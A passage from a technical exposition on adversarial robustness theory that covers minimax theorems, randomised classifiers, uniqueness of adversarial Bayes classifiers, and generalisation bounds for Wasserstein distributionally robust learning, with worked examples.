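Suppose the two classes are equally likely and normally distributed with variance 1, with mean 1 for positives and −1 for negatives. Without an attack, the best rule predicts positive when the input is above 0. It misclassifies positives that fall more than one standard deviation below their mean and negatives that fall more than one standard deviation above theirs. Its error is $\Phi(-1)\approx0.159$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function.

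At radius 0.5, an attacker can push every positive below 0.5 and every negative above −0.5 across the threshold, so the adversarial risk of this rule is $\Phi(-0.5)\approx0.309$. No other classifier does better, because the attacker can move every positive down by 0.5 and every negative up by 0.5. The shifted classes have means 0.5 and −0.5, and the best rule for them is still to predict positive above 0, with error 0.309. The threshold and this shift therefore form a saddle point.

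Other attacks raise the threshold's error just as much but do not belong to a saddle point. Suppose the attacker moves only the points whose classification changes, shifting positives between 0 and 0.5 down by 0.5 and negatives between −0.5 and 0 up by 0.5. The error of the threshold is still 0.309, but the interval from −0.5 to 0 now contains only positives, and the interval from 0 to 0.5 only negatives. A learner who knows this attack can swap the labels on these intervals and reach an error of $\Phi(-1.5)\approx0.067$, which is lower than the error with no attack. The full shift prevents this because it also moves points whose classification does not change, which keeps the classes mixed near 0.

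At radius 1 the attacker can move both classes onto the same distribution, centred at 0, and force an error of 1/2. Frank (2024) shows in *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* that for larger radii the threshold at 0 is no longer optimal and the best rules give every input the same label. At radius 1.5, for example, the threshold has adversarial risk 0.69, while a constant prediction has 0.5.

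### The theorem for surrogate losses

Training usually minimises a surrogate loss, so it matters whether the order of moves is also irrelevant for that loss. Let $f(x)$ be a real-valued score whose sign gives the predicted label, with loss $\phi(f(x))$ on positives and $\phi(-f(x))$ on negatives. Frank and Niles-Weed (2022), in *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification*, prove that the lowest adversarial surrogate risk equals the highest surrogate risk an attacker can force by committing first to one of the same pairs $(Q_+,Q_-)$ as before. The loss must be non-negative, non-increasing and lower semicontinuous (taking the lower value wherever it jumps), and it must tend to 0 as its argument tends to infinity. Both sides have optimal choices if the score may take infinite values.

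A classifier $f$ and an attack $(Q_+,Q_-)$ form a saddle point exactly when two conditions hold. First, no attack within the radius gives $f$ a higher expected loss than $(Q_+,Q_-)$. Second, if $s$ is the share of positives among the altered examples at a location $x$, the score $t=f(x)$ minimises the expected loss $s\,\phi(t)+(1-s)\,\phi(-t)$.

For the two normal distributions and the exponential loss $\phi(t)=e^{-t}$, the best score at $x$ is $\tfrac12\log\frac{s}{1-s}$, where $s$ is the share of positives at $x$. After each class shifts by 0.5, $s=1/(1+e^{-x})$, so the best score is $x/2$. This score increases with $x$, so moving positives down and negatives up is the worst attack on it, and both conditions hold. The lowest adversarial exponential risk is $e^{-1/8}\approx0.88$. Without an attack, the best score is $x$ and the risk is $e^{-1/2}\approx0.61$.

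Because the adversarial surrogate risk may not be convex in $f$, Frank and Niles-Weed replace $\phi(f)$ and $\phi(-f)$ by separate functions $u$ and $v$. They require only that, for every share $s$ of positives, the average $s\,u+(1-s)\,v$ is at least the lowest expected loss at that share. This enlarged problem is convex, and a standard duality theorem shows that its value equals that of the attacker's problem. They then show that the enlargement does not lower the minimum. For the exponential loss, an optimal pair $(u,v)$ comes from a single score, and the corresponding share of positives determines an optimal score for every other loss that meets the conditions.

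Frank and Niles-Weed derive the theorem for classification errors in a few lines in their paper on consistency. They use the ramp loss $\min(1,\max(0,1-t/\rho))$ for some $\rho>0$, which is never below the 0-1 loss. Both losses have the same lowest expected value, $\min(s,1-s)$, at every share $s$, so an attacker who moves first can force the same amount under either loss. This amount equals the lowest adversarial ramp risk, which is at least the lowest adversarial 0-1 risk. The lowest adversarial 0-1 risk is in turn at least what the attacker can force by moving first, so all three quantities are equal.

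There is also an attack that is optimal for all these surrogate losses at once. Frank and Niles-Weed suggest that this may help explain transfer attacks, in which inputs altered to fool one neural network also fool another. If the strongest attack depends on the data distribution and not on the model, it should work against every network close to the optimum. The theorem covers only exact minimisers, and Frank and Niles-Weed leave open how to compute such an attack.

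### Three classes

With three classes, the order of moves can matter. Suppose three equally likely classes sit at the corners of an equilateral triangle with side 1.9, and the attacker can move each point by up to 1. The attacker can move any two classes to the midpoint between them, because the corners are less than 2 apart. It cannot move all three to a common point, because even the centre of the triangle, which minimises the largest distance to the corners, is $1.9/\sqrt3\approx1.097$ from each.

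Every two attack sets overlap, so the attacker can make any deterministic classifier fail on at least one class of each pair. At most one class is then safe, and the classifier's adversarial risk is at least 2/3. Predicting the same class everywhere gives a risk of exactly 2/3.

A randomised classifier outputs probabilities and draws its label from them. The attacker knows the probabilities but must choose a location before the draw. Suppose the classifier picks each of the two possible classes with probability 1/2 where two attack sets overlap, and picks the only possible class where there is just one attack set. Since no location belongs to all three attack sets, this rule covers every location the attacker can choose. The attacker can then raise the error probability on each class to 1/2 but no higher, so the adversarial risk is 1/2.

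The attacker can enforce this value of 1/2 by sending half of each class to the midpoint of each adjacent side. Every midpoint then holds probability 1/6 from each of two classes, so no classifier, even a randomised one, can be right on more than half of it. The game therefore has a saddle point with value 1/2 if the learner may randomise. Without randomisation there is no saddle point, because the attacker can force an error of 2/3 by moving last but only 1/2 by moving first.

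| Side of the triangle | Attack sets that share a location | Best deterministic risk | Best randomised risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $\sqrt3\approx1.73$ | All three | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Above $\sqrt3$, up to 2 | Each pair, but not all three | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Above 2 | None | 0 | 0 |

The matching argument for two classes does not work here because the conflicts form a triangle. The classifier must fail on at least two of the three classes, which have a total probability of 2/3. But the attacker must split each class's probability of 1/3 between its two neighbours, and so can match a total of only 1/2.

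### When randomising helps

A mixed equilibrium is one in which at least one side randomises. In the triangle, the learner can reach one by flipping a fair coin to choose between two deterministic rules. With the classes numbered 1, 2 and 3, the first rule predicts 1 where the attack sets of 1 and 2 overlap, 2 where those of 2 and 3 overlap, and 3 where those of 3 and 1 overlap. The second rule predicts the other class in each overlap. Each class has one overlap where the first rule is wrong and another where the second is wrong, so each rule alone has adversarial risk 1. The mixture has adversarial risk 1/2, because the attacker must choose an overlap before the coin lands. An attacker who sees the result first can still force an error every time.

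Researchers have disagreed about whether randomisation helps when there are two classes. Pinot and colleagues argued in 2020 that it does, after proving that a game between a deterministic classifier and a certain kind of attacker has no equilibrium. In 2021 Meunier and colleagues proved that mixed equilibria exist when the learner draws a classifier at random from a parametrised family. Pydi and Jog's theorem gives a saddle point with a deterministic classifier. These results are compatible because they concern different games.

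Under the standard attack, randomising gives no advantage when there are two classes and the learner may use any measurable classifier. Let $g(x)$ be the probability that a randomised classifier predicts positive at $x$, and let $h_t$ be the deterministic rule that predicts positive wherever $g(x)>t$. The error that an attacker can force on a negative example is the largest value of $g$ on its attack set. This is also the fraction of thresholds $t$ between 0 and 1 for which the attacker can make $h_t$ err on that example. The same reasoning applies to positives, so

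$$R_\varepsilon(g)=\int_0^1R_\varepsilon(h_t)\,dt.$$

At least one $h_t$ must do as well as this average.

If the learner must choose from a restricted class, $h_t$ may lie outside it. Suppose all examples are positives at 0, the radius is 1, and the learner has only two rules, "positive above −0.5" and "positive below 0.5". The attacker defeats the first by moving the examples to −1 and the second by moving them to 1. Choosing between the rules with a fair coin flip lowers the adversarial risk from 1 to 1/2. The rule "always positive" would lower it to 0, but it is outside the learner's class.

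Randomising can also help when the attacker incurs a penalty for moving examples, as in the game that Pinot and colleagues studied. Suppose negatives at 0 and positives at 1 are equally likely, the radius is 1/2, and the penalty is 0.25 for each example moved. The only point both classes can reach is 1/2. A deterministic classifier must give that point one label, so the attacker moves the other class there and gains $\tfrac12(1-0.25)=0.375$. If the classifier instead predicts each label there with probability 1/2, the attacker gains only $0.5-0.25=0.25$ by moving both classes there. Without the penalty, the attacker would gain 1/2 in both cases.

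The cost also removes the saddle point for the two normal distributions. The full shift moves many points whose classification by the threshold does not change, and an attacker who incurs a cost for each move does better to leave them in place. The learner can exploit the resulting attack by relabelling the intervals around 0.

### A transport problem with several classes

García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim extended the matching argument to any number of classes in 2022. At each location, the learner can be right about at most one class, and does best to choose the one with the most probability there. The attacker therefore tries to make these largest amounts add up to as little as possible. If $Q_i$ is the altered distribution of class $i$, this is the same as finding the smallest measure $\Lambda$ that is at least as large as every $Q_i$ everywhere:

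$$\text{lowest adversarial risk}=1-\min\big\{\Lambda(\mathbb{R}^d):\ \Lambda\ge Q_i\ \text{and}\ W_\infty(P_i,Q_i)\le\varepsilon\ \text{for every class } i\big\}.$$

Here, the risk means the lowest risk over all randomised classifiers. Kim and Kwon describe the minimisation as a generalised barycentre problem, where a barycentre is a distribution central to several others. In the triangle, $\Lambda$ puts mass 1/6 on each of the three midpoints, so its total mass is 1/2.

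The same problem can be written as multimarginal optimal transport, which couples several distributions instead of two. A transport plan sorts the examples into groups that meet at a common location, with at most one example from each class. The learner can be right about only one member of each group, so the attacker tries to minimise the groups' total probability weight. In the triangle, the attacker can form only pairs, each taking 1/6 from each of two classes. If all three attack sets met, the attacker could use groups of three, with a total weight of 1/3, and force an error of 2/3. Kim and Kwon note that this formulation gives an exact formula for the risk and an algorithm to approximate it, and that an optimal randomised classifier and an optimal attack exist under mild conditions.

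The value of the game can nevertheless jump when the data change slightly. Kim and Kwon give an example with three points in the plane that can all reach $(0,0)$ under an attack of radius 1 in the $\ell_1$ distance, which sums the absolute changes in the coordinates. Moving the third point away by any amount separates its attack set from the other two, which still overlap. If the classes are equally likely, the value drops from 2/3 to 1/3. Such jumps make it harder to determine whether saddle points computed from samples converge to those of the population.

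### When the best classifier is unique

An adversarial Bayes classifier is one with the lowest adversarial risk among all measurable classifiers. With two classes, the minimax theorem guarantees that one exists, and there may be several. If $G_1$ and $G_2$ are the positive regions of two adversarial Bayes classifiers, then the inequality for enlarged regions and its counterpart for positives imply that the risks of $G_1\cup G_2$ and $G_1\cap G_2$ add up to at most twice the minimum. Both regions therefore also define adversarial Bayes classifiers.

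In ordinary classification, two rules count as the same if they differ only on a set of probability zero, but under attack their risks can differ. Relabelling a single point of probability zero lets the attacker turn every example of one class within $\varepsilon$ of that point into an error. Conversely, changing a rule on a set of positive probability can leave its adversarial risk unchanged.

One of Frank's examples shows this. Negatives have density 1/5 on $[-\tfrac14,\tfrac14]$, and positives have density 3/5 on the rest of $[-1,1]$. At radius 0.15, always predicting positive is optimal, with adversarial risk 0.1. Labeling any part of $[-0.1,0.1]$ negative leaves this risk unchanged, because the attacker cannot move positives into the interior of that interval and can still move every negative out of it. Labeling the whole interval negative lowers the ordinary error from 0.1 to 0.06.

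Frank calls two adversarial Bayes classifiers with positive regions $G_1$ and $G_2$ equivalent up to degeneracy if every measurable region between $G_1\cap G_2$ and $G_1\cup G_2$ is also the positive region of an adversarial Bayes classifier. The adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy if all adversarial Bayes classifiers are equivalent in this sense. When the data have a density and $\varepsilon>0$, uniqueness up to degeneracy holds exactly when some optimal attack leaves zero probability on locations where the two labels are equally likely.

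For the two normal distributions at radius 0.5, the optimal shift makes the labels equally likely only at 0, which has probability zero, so the threshold is unique up to degeneracy. At radius 1 or more, every optimal attack makes the labels equally likely everywhere, and this uniqueness fails. "Always positive" and "always negative" are then both optimal. A rule that alternates between labels on very short intervals lies between them but has adversarial risk 1.

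Uniqueness can also fail at every positive radius even when the ordinary Bayes classifier is unique. In another of Frank's examples, inputs are uniform on $[-1,1]$, and the probability of a positive label is 1/4 for inputs up to 0 and 3/4 for inputs above 0. For radii up to 1/3, every threshold between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ has the same adversarial risk, $\tfrac14+\tfrac34\varepsilon$. Raising a threshold $y$ slightly exposes more positives near $y+\varepsilon$ to attack and protects more negatives near $y-\varepsilon$. Both have density 3/8, so the effects cancel. An optimal attack gives both classes this density throughout $[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]$, which makes the labels equally likely on a region of positive probability.

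In a third example, uniqueness fails at only one radius. On $[-1,1]$, positives have density $(1-x)/3$ and negatives $(1+x)/6$. For small radii, the best rule predicts positive below $(1+\varepsilon)/3$ and has adversarial risk $\tfrac29(1+\varepsilon)^2$. Always predicting positive has risk 1/3. The two risks are equal at $\varepsilon=\sqrt{3/2}-1\approx0.22$, and beyond that radius the constant rule is better. Frank finds that uniqueness often fails at only a few radii when the classes have unequal probabilities, but has no general explanation.

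In one dimension, for data with a density, Frank also proves that every adversarial Bayes classifier is equivalent to one whose positive and negative regions consist of intervals longer than $2\varepsilon$. Much less is known in higher dimensions. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) shows that, for data with a density, minimising a convex surrogate leads to a robust classifier exactly when the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique.

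## Risk bounds from worst-case distributions

The worst-case-distribution risk around $P$ is an upper bound on the adversarial risk, but the learner can compute the worst-case risk only for a ball around the training sample. A risk bound therefore has to control the difference between the worst-case risks around $P$ and around the sample.

Let $P_n$ be the distribution that puts probability $1/n$ on each training example. Each hypothesis $h$ has a loss function $f(z)=\ell(h(x),y)$, and $F$ is the class of these functions. Suppose that all losses lie between 0 and $M$, and that no two examples are farther apart than $\Delta$. Write $S_p(Q,f)$ for the worst-case-distribution risk over the order-$p$ ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around a distribution $Q$. By the duality formula,

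$$S_p(Q,f)=\min_{\lambda\ge0}\big\{\lambda\varepsilon^p+\mathbb{E}_Q[\varphi_{\lambda,f}]\big\},$$

where $\varphi_{\lambda,f}(z)$ is the supremum of $f(z')-\lambda\,d(z,z')^p$ over all $z'$.

### Comparing the two balls

Lee and Raginsky start from the multiplier $\hat\lambda$ that attains the minimum for the sample. It may not be optimal for $P$, but every multiplier gives an upper bound there. Inserting $\hat\lambda$ into both formulas yields

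$$S_p(P,f)-S_p(P_n,f)\le\big[\hat\lambda\varepsilon^p+\mathbb{E}_P\varphi_{\hat\lambda,f}\big]-\big[\hat\lambda\varepsilon^p+\mathbb{E}_{P_n}\varphi_{\hat\lambda,f}\big]=\mathbb{E}_P\varphi_{\hat\lambda,f}-\mathbb{E}_{P_n}\varphi_{\hat\lambda,f}.$$

The budget terms cancel, leaving the difference between a population mean and a sample mean. As with robust ERM, the bound on this difference has to be uniform, here over all functions $\varphi_{\lambda,f}$ with $f$ in $F$ and $\lambda$ in an interval that is certain to contain $\hat\lambda$.

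To find the interval, suppose every loss is $L$-Lipschitz, which means that it changes by at most $L$ times the distance between two examples. The attacker can always leave an example in place, so $\varphi_{\lambda,f}\ge f$ and

$$\hat\lambda\varepsilon^p\le S_p(P_n,f)-\mathbb{E}_{P_n}[f]\le L\varepsilon.$$

Hence $\hat\lambda$ lies between 0 and $L/\varepsilon^{p-1}$.

The last step measures the size of the combined class. Changing $f$ by at most $\eta$ everywhere changes $\varphi_{\lambda,f}$ by at most $\eta$, and changing $\lambda$ by $\eta$ changes it by at most $\eta\Delta^p$. A grid of loss functions together with a grid of multipliers therefore covers the class. Instead of a single grid, Lee and Raginsky use a sequence of ever finer ones and add up the cost of passing from each to the next. The total is Dudley's entropy integral,

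$$C(F)=\int_0^\infty\sqrt{\log N(F,u)}\,du,$$

where $N(F,u)$ is the covering number of $F$ at precision $u$. Precision here refers to the largest difference between two loss functions over all possible examples. Differences on the support of $P$ would not be enough, because the attacker can move examples to places where $P$ has no mass.

Let $\hat f$ be the loss function of the minimax estimator, which minimises $S_p(P_n,f)$ over $F$. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

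$$S_p(P,\hat f)-\min_{f\in F}S_p(P,f)\le\frac{48\,C(F)}{\sqrt n}+\frac{48L\Delta^p}{\sqrt n\,\varepsilon^{p-1}}+3M\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The middle term is the cost of searching over multipliers, and it is proportional to the length of their interval.

The benchmark in this theorem is the lowest worst-case-distribution risk in the class, which may be higher than the lowest adversarial risk. For an $L$-Lipschitz loss the two differ by at most $L\varepsilon$, so the adversarial risk of $\hat f$ exceeds the best in the class by at most the right-hand side plus $L\varepsilon$. The added term does not shrink as $n$ grows. Ordinary empirical risk minimisation, which does not account for the attack, also has excess adversarial risk of at most its ordinary excess risk plus $L\varepsilon$. The theorem shows that the minimax estimator solves the problem over the ball, but not that it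 is more robust to a per-example attacker than an ordinarily trained estimator.

### Why the order of the ball matters

At order 1, the middle term becomes $48L\Delta/\sqrt n$, which does not depend on the radius, so the bound has the usual $1/\sqrt n$ rate at every radius, including zero. At higher orders, the middle term grows without limit as $\varepsilon$ approaches zero, even though the problem at $\varepsilon=0$ is ordinary empirical risk minimisation.

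The cause is the multiplier $\lambda$, which is large enough to offset the gain from every move only if $f(z')-f(z)\le\lambda\,d(z,z')^p$ for all pairs of points. When $p>1$ and two points are close, $d^p$ is far smaller than $d$, so on an interval no finite $\lambda$ satisfies this condition unless $f$ is constant. For the loss $f(z)=z$ and an order-2 ball of radius $\varepsilon$, the optimal multiplier away from the edges of the space is $1/(2\varepsilon)$, which is 5 at radius 0.1 and 50 at radius 0.01.

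This conflicts with the reduction from attacks to distributions, which becomes tighter as the order rises. With $\Delta=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the middle term at order 10 is a billion times its value at order 1. The argument therefore works best at the lowest order, where the reduction is loosest.

### Losses without a common Lipschitz constant

Lee and Raginsky also prove a data-dependent bound that requires no Lipschitz condition. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every $f$ in $F$ satisfies

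$$S_p(P,f)\le\min_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{(\lambda+1)\varepsilon^p+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\varphi_{\lambda,f}(z_i)+M\sqrt{\frac{\log(\lambda+1)}{n}}\Big\}+\frac{24\,C(F)}{\sqrt n}+M\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

If the multiplier is fixed in advance, the proof only needs to cover $F$. It applies this simpler bound to each $\lambda=k$ for $k=1,2,3,\dots$, with failure probability proportional to $1/k^2$. A union bound then shows that all these bounds hold simultaneously, which adds the logarithmic term. Rounding the best multiplier up to the next integer adds at most $\varepsilon^p$. A learner can compute the right-hand side from the training data and known properties of the class, but the extra $\varepsilon^p$ does not shrink as the sample grows.

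An excess-risk bound needs a limit on the multiplier, and one smooth hypothesis is enough to supply it. Suppose some $f_0$ in $F$ satisfies $f_0(z)\le C_0\,d(z,z_0)^p$ for a fixed point $z_0$. In regression with squared error, the rule that always predicts 0 qualifies at order 2, since its loss $y^2$ is at most the squared distance from $(x,y)$ to $(x_0,0)$. The minimax estimator does at least as well as $f_0$ on the ball around the sample, which limits $\hat\lambda\varepsilon^p$ to the worst-case risk of $f_0$. The middle term of the excess-risk bound becomes

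$$\frac{24\,C_0(2\Delta)^p}{\sqrt n}\Big(1+\Big(\frac{\Delta}{\varepsilon}\Big)^p\Big).$$

This term falls as the radius grows, because a larger ball rules out hypotheses whose loss rises sharply near the data. It diverges as $\varepsilon$ tends to 0, even at order 1. The smooth hypothesis can improve only the constant, because no loss exceeds $M$ and the multiplier is therefore always at most $M/\varepsilon^p$, which grows at the same rate as the term when the radius shrinks.

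### A bound on the adversarial risk

Tu and colleagues apply the order-1 argument to attacks under a weaker condition than Lipschitz continuity. For each loss function $f$ and starting point $z$, they require only that some constant $\lambda$, which may depend on both, satisfies $f(z')-f(z)\le\lambda\,d(z,z')$ for all $z'$. This limits only increases in the loss from $z$. The function $f(z)=1-\sqrt z$ on $[0,1]$ meets this condition but is not Lipschitz. From any $z>0$, the steepest average increase is $1/\sqrt z$, reached by moving to 0. This rate is finite for each $z$ but grows without bound as $z$ approaches 0. At $z=0$ the loss is already at its maximum, so it cannot increase.

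Let $\lambda_f^+$ be the steepest average rate at which $f$ can rise from any training example. At this multiplier the penalty cancels every possible gain, so the attacker leaves all training examples in place and $\varphi_{\lambda,f}=f$ on the sample. The duality formula then gives $S_1(P_n,f)\le\frac1n\sum_i f(z_i)+\lambda_f^+\varepsilon$. Combining this with the bound on $S_1(P,f)-S_1(P_n,f)$, Tu and colleagues obtain, with probability at least $1-\delta$ for every hypothesis in the class,

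$$R_\varepsilon(h)\le\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n f(z_i)+\lambda_f^+\varepsilon+\frac{48\,C(F)}{\sqrt n}+\frac{12\sqrt\pi\,\Lambda_\varepsilon\Delta}{\sqrt n}+M\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Here $\Lambda_\varepsilon$ is the length of an interval that contains the optimal multipliers of all hypotheses on all possible samples. The attack adds a term linear in $\varepsilon$ and a complexity term to the ordinary risk bound. The linear term suggests training by minimising the ordinary training loss plus a penalty on $\lambda_f^+$. Since $\lambda_f^+$ is hard to compute, Tu and colleagues propose using an upper bound on it, scaled by a factor between 0 and 1 that the learner chooses by grid search.

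They work out three cases, all with inputs of Euclidean norm at most $r$:

- For a linear support vector machine with hinge loss and weight norm at most $b$, the main complexity term is $144\,br\sqrt{d/n}$, and $\lambda_f^+$ is at most the larger of $\|w\|$ and $\max_i 2y_i\,w\cdot x_i$.
- For a neural network, the loss is 1 when the correct class does not have the highest score and falls linearly to 0 as its lead reaches $\gamma$. Let $W$ be the largest layer width, including the input and output layers. Let $\rho_i$ limit the slope of the activation function in layer $i$, $s_i$ the factor by which its weight matrix can stretch a vector, and $b_i$ the root of the sum of its squared weights. The main term is $\frac{288\,rW}{\gamma\sqrt n}\prod_i\rho_is_i\big(\sum_i\sqrt{b_i/s_i}\big)^2$. The number of classes enters only through $W$.
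- Principal component analysis (PCA) projects unlabelled data onto a $k$-dimensional subspace, and the loss is the squared distance from a point to its projection. The main term is $576\,r^2k\sqrt{d/n}$, and $\lambda_f^+$ is at most $r$ plus the largest distance from a training point to its projection.

In the support vector machine bound, the quantity $2y_i\,w\cdot x_i$ appears because the order-1 ball allows labels to change, and it makes the bound penalise confident correct answers. If labels were fixed, the bound would need only $\|w\|$.

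### How large the bounds are

MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each. If both norm limits for the support vector machine are 1, the hinge loss never exceeds 2. But the main complexity term for data of this size is $144\times28/245\approx16.5$, so the theorem gives no new information about the adversarial risk.

The table's entries for the other models rest on similarly favourable assumptions. The network has two layers, width 784, and every norm, slope and margin equal to 1. PCA keeps ten components, and its inputs have norm at most 1.

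| Model | Largest possible loss | Main complexity term at $n=60{,}000$ | Examples needed to bring it below the largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear support vector machine | 2 | 16.5 | 4.1 million |
| Two-layer network | 1 | 3,687 | 816 billion |
| PCA, ten components | 1 | 658 | 26 billion |

Loose arithmetic explains part of this. In the support vector machine case, the proof rounds an integral of about 0.47 up to 1, and keeping the exact value would lower 16.5 to about 7.8. The factor of 28 is $\sqrt d$, which enters because the proof covers the class over all possible examples. With a Gaussian kernel of width $\sigma$, the constant of Tu and colleagues depends exponentially on dimension through the factor $(32+1280d/\sigma^2)^{(d+1)/2}$, which exceeds $10^{1200}$ for $d=784$ and $\sigma^2=d$. They acknowledge that their covering numbers force a dependence on dimension and suggest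 that Rademacher complexity might avoid it.

A more direct argument confirms this for the linear support vector machine. Moving an input by at most $\varepsilon$ raises the hinge loss by at most $\varepsilon\|w\|$, so the adversarial risk exceeds the ordinary risk by at most $\varepsilon\|w\|$. The standard Rademacher bound for linear rules then limits the gap between training and population loss to $2/\sqrt n\approx0.008$, plus about 0.01 for 95% confidence. The total is about a thousandth of the earlier bound of 16.5. That bound is therefore large because of how it was proved, not because learning under attack is difficult.

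### The extra term at small and large radii

Tu and colleagues state that the extra complexity term, $12\sqrt\pi\,\Lambda_\varepsilon\Delta/\sqrt n$, vanishes at $\varepsilon=0$ and as $\varepsilon$ tends to infinity. They present this as an advantage over Lee and Raginsky, whose order-1 term does not depend on the radius. They also prove that for a single hypothesis and sample, the interval of possible multipliers shrinks to the point $\lambda_f^+$ as $\varepsilon$ tends to 0. A reader might infer that the extra term also tends to 0 as the attack weakens.

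That conclusion does not follow, because $\Lambda_\varepsilon$ measures an interval that covers all hypotheses. For example, in a support vector machine with norms at most 1, the rule with $w=0$ has loss 1 everywhere, so its $\lambda_f^+$ is 0. A rule with $\|w\|=1$ typically has $\lambda_f^+$ between 1 and 2, since moving an input against the weights raises the loss at rate 1. As $\varepsilon$ approaches 0, each rule's interval shrinks to a point, but these points still spread over a range of length at least 1. The extra term therefore stays between about 0.26 and 0.52 for 60,000 examples, however weak the attack.

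When $\varepsilon=0$, the budget term $\lambda\varepsilon$ disappears, so a large multiplier does not increase the bound, and any $\lambda\ge L$ is optimal for every $L$-Lipschitz loss. One multiplier then works for the whole class, so no search is needed and the extra complexity term is zero. The bound therefore jumps at $\varepsilon=0$, even though the worst-case-distribution risk differs from the ordinary risk by at most $L\varepsilon$. For Lipschitz losses, adding $L\varepsilon$ to an ordinary risk bound avoids this jump and gives a guarantee with no extra complexity term at any radius.

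The term does shrink at large radii, because $\hat\lambda\le M/\varepsilon$. Tu and colleagues explain that a strong attacker makes different hypotheses perform alike, which leaves less to learn. For the support vector machine, however, $M/\varepsilon$ falls below the general limit of 2 only when $\varepsilon>1$. The attacker can then move every input to the origin, where every linear rule has hinge loss 1, so the bound improves only when no rule in the class can resist the attack.

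### Fixing the multiplier in advance

The bounds so far assume that the learner can find the minimax estimator, which requires solving the attacker's problem exactly. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, make this feasible by fixing $\lambda$ instead of the radius and minimising the average of $\varphi_{\lambda,f}(z_i)$ over the training set. Their usual transport cost is the squared distance between inputs, with an infinite cost for changing a label, so the corresponding ball has order 2 and excludes distributions obtained by changing labels.

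If the gradient of the loss changes smoothly with the input, then for large enough $\lambda$ the penalty outweighs any upward curvature in the loss. The attacker's problem is then strongly concave, so it has a single peak, which gradient ascent finds quickly. Each training step draws an example, moves it towards the peak, and updates the model on the altered example. Training takes five to ten times as long as ordinary training. The method needs smooth activation functions, because finding the worst perturbation is NP-hard in general for networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output $\max(0,t)$.

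Training at a fixed $\lambda$ also yields a certificate. Any multiplier gives an upper bound in the duality formula, so with high probability

$$S_2(P,f)\le\lambda\varepsilon^2+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\varphi_{\lambda,f}(z_i)+\text{a complexity term}.$$

For a model with $k$ parameters, the complexity term is of order $\sqrt{k/n}$. The certificate holds for every radius. Apart from the complexity term, it is tightest when the radius equals the root-mean-square distance by which the attack moves the training examples.

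The loss $f(z)=z$ with $\lambda=5$ shows why. Moving an example up by $t$ gives the attacker a penalised gain of $t-5t^2$, which peaks at 0.05 when $t=0.1$. At radius 0.1, the certificate bounds the rise in expected loss by $5\times0.01+0.05=0.1$, which is exactly what an attacker with this radius can achieve. At radius 0.2, the bound is 0.25, while the true maximum is 0.2.

Sinha and colleagues state their theorem for all multipliers at once, but their proof controls only one fixed multiplier. A learner who picks the multiplier $\lambda$ after seeing the data needs a further correction, such as the logarithmic term in the data-dependent bound of Lee and Raginsky. Sinha and colleagues also warn that their complexity terms may be too large for security-critical applications. They suggest computing the certificate on test examples instead, where duality bounds the worst-case loss around the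 test set without a complexity term. If the model and multiplier are fixed before the test, Hoeffding's inequality is enough to extend this bound to the population. With 10,000 test examples and a loss between 0 and 1, the correction at 95% confidence is about 0.012.

Sinha and colleagues trained a convolutional network this way on MNIST and compared it with networks trained by ordinary and other adversarial methods. All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on unaltered test images. Under small attacks the new method was at least as robust as the alternatives, but under large attacks it did worse, especially when the attacker could change every pixel. The chosen $\lambda$ made the attacker's problem strongly concave for 98% of the training images. In the plots, the certificate lies above the worst-case test loss and is close to it near the achieved radius. These curves leave out the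 complexity term, so they show that the computable part of the certificate is accurate but don't show whether the full bound is useful.

### Weakening the dependence on dimension

A Wasserstein ball around the sample can also be made large enough to contain $P$. If $W_p(P_n,P)\le\varepsilon$, then the expected loss of every hypothesis under $P$ is at most its worst-case risk over the ball, and no complexity term is necessary. The ball then protects against sampling error, either in addition to an attack or instead of one.

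The difficulty is the size of the ball. In dimension $d>2$, a sample of $n$ points typically lies at a distance of order $n^{-1/d}$ from its population. For $d=784$, increasing the sample from one example to 60,000 multiplies $n^{-1/d}$ by 0.986, and halving it takes about $10^{236}$ times as many examples.

*Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Gao, 2020) avoids this by requiring only that the worst-case risk over the ball exceed the true risk of each hypothesis, which can hold even if the ball does not contain $P$. For a fixed $L$-Lipschitz loss, the sample mean falls short of the true mean by at most $L\sqrt{\tau\log(1/\delta)/n}$ with probability $1-\delta$, where $\tau$ depends on how strongly $P$ concentrates. The worst-case risk over an order-1 ball can exceed the sample mean by as much as $L$ times the radius, so a radius of order $1/\sqrt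 n$ makes up the shortfall.

For a whole hypothesis class, Gao first uses covering numbers, which give a radius of order $\sqrt{d/n}$, up to logarithmic factors, for a model with $d$ parameters. A finer argument based on local Rademacher complexity compares only hypotheses whose losses vary by similar amounts, and in several examples it reduces the radius to order $1/\sqrt n$. The results hold for Wasserstein orders between 1 and 2, with a remainder typically of order $1/n$. They also require a condition on $P$, which any distribution on a bounded set satisfies at Wasserstein order 1 but which is stronger at order 2.

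*Exact Generalization Guarantees for (Regularized) Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Models* (Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick, 2023) removes the remainder for order-2 balls. For radii from order $1/\sqrt n$ up to about half a critical radius, the worst-case risk around the sample is an upper bound on the expected loss under $P$ and under every distribution in a slightly smaller ball around $P$. Beyond the critical radius, an attacker can move all the mass to the worst possible examples for some hypothesis, so the worst-case risk of that hypothesis equals its largest loss.

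This second part gives a guarantee against attacks if the learner trains with a radius larger than the attack radius by an amount of order $1/\sqrt n$. With high probability, the training objective is then an upper bound on the adversarial risk for every hypothesis in the class. The objective is the order-2 worst-case risk, so it can be much higher than the adversarial risk. The theorem also assumes twice-differentiable losses, which rules out the hinge loss and ReLU networks.

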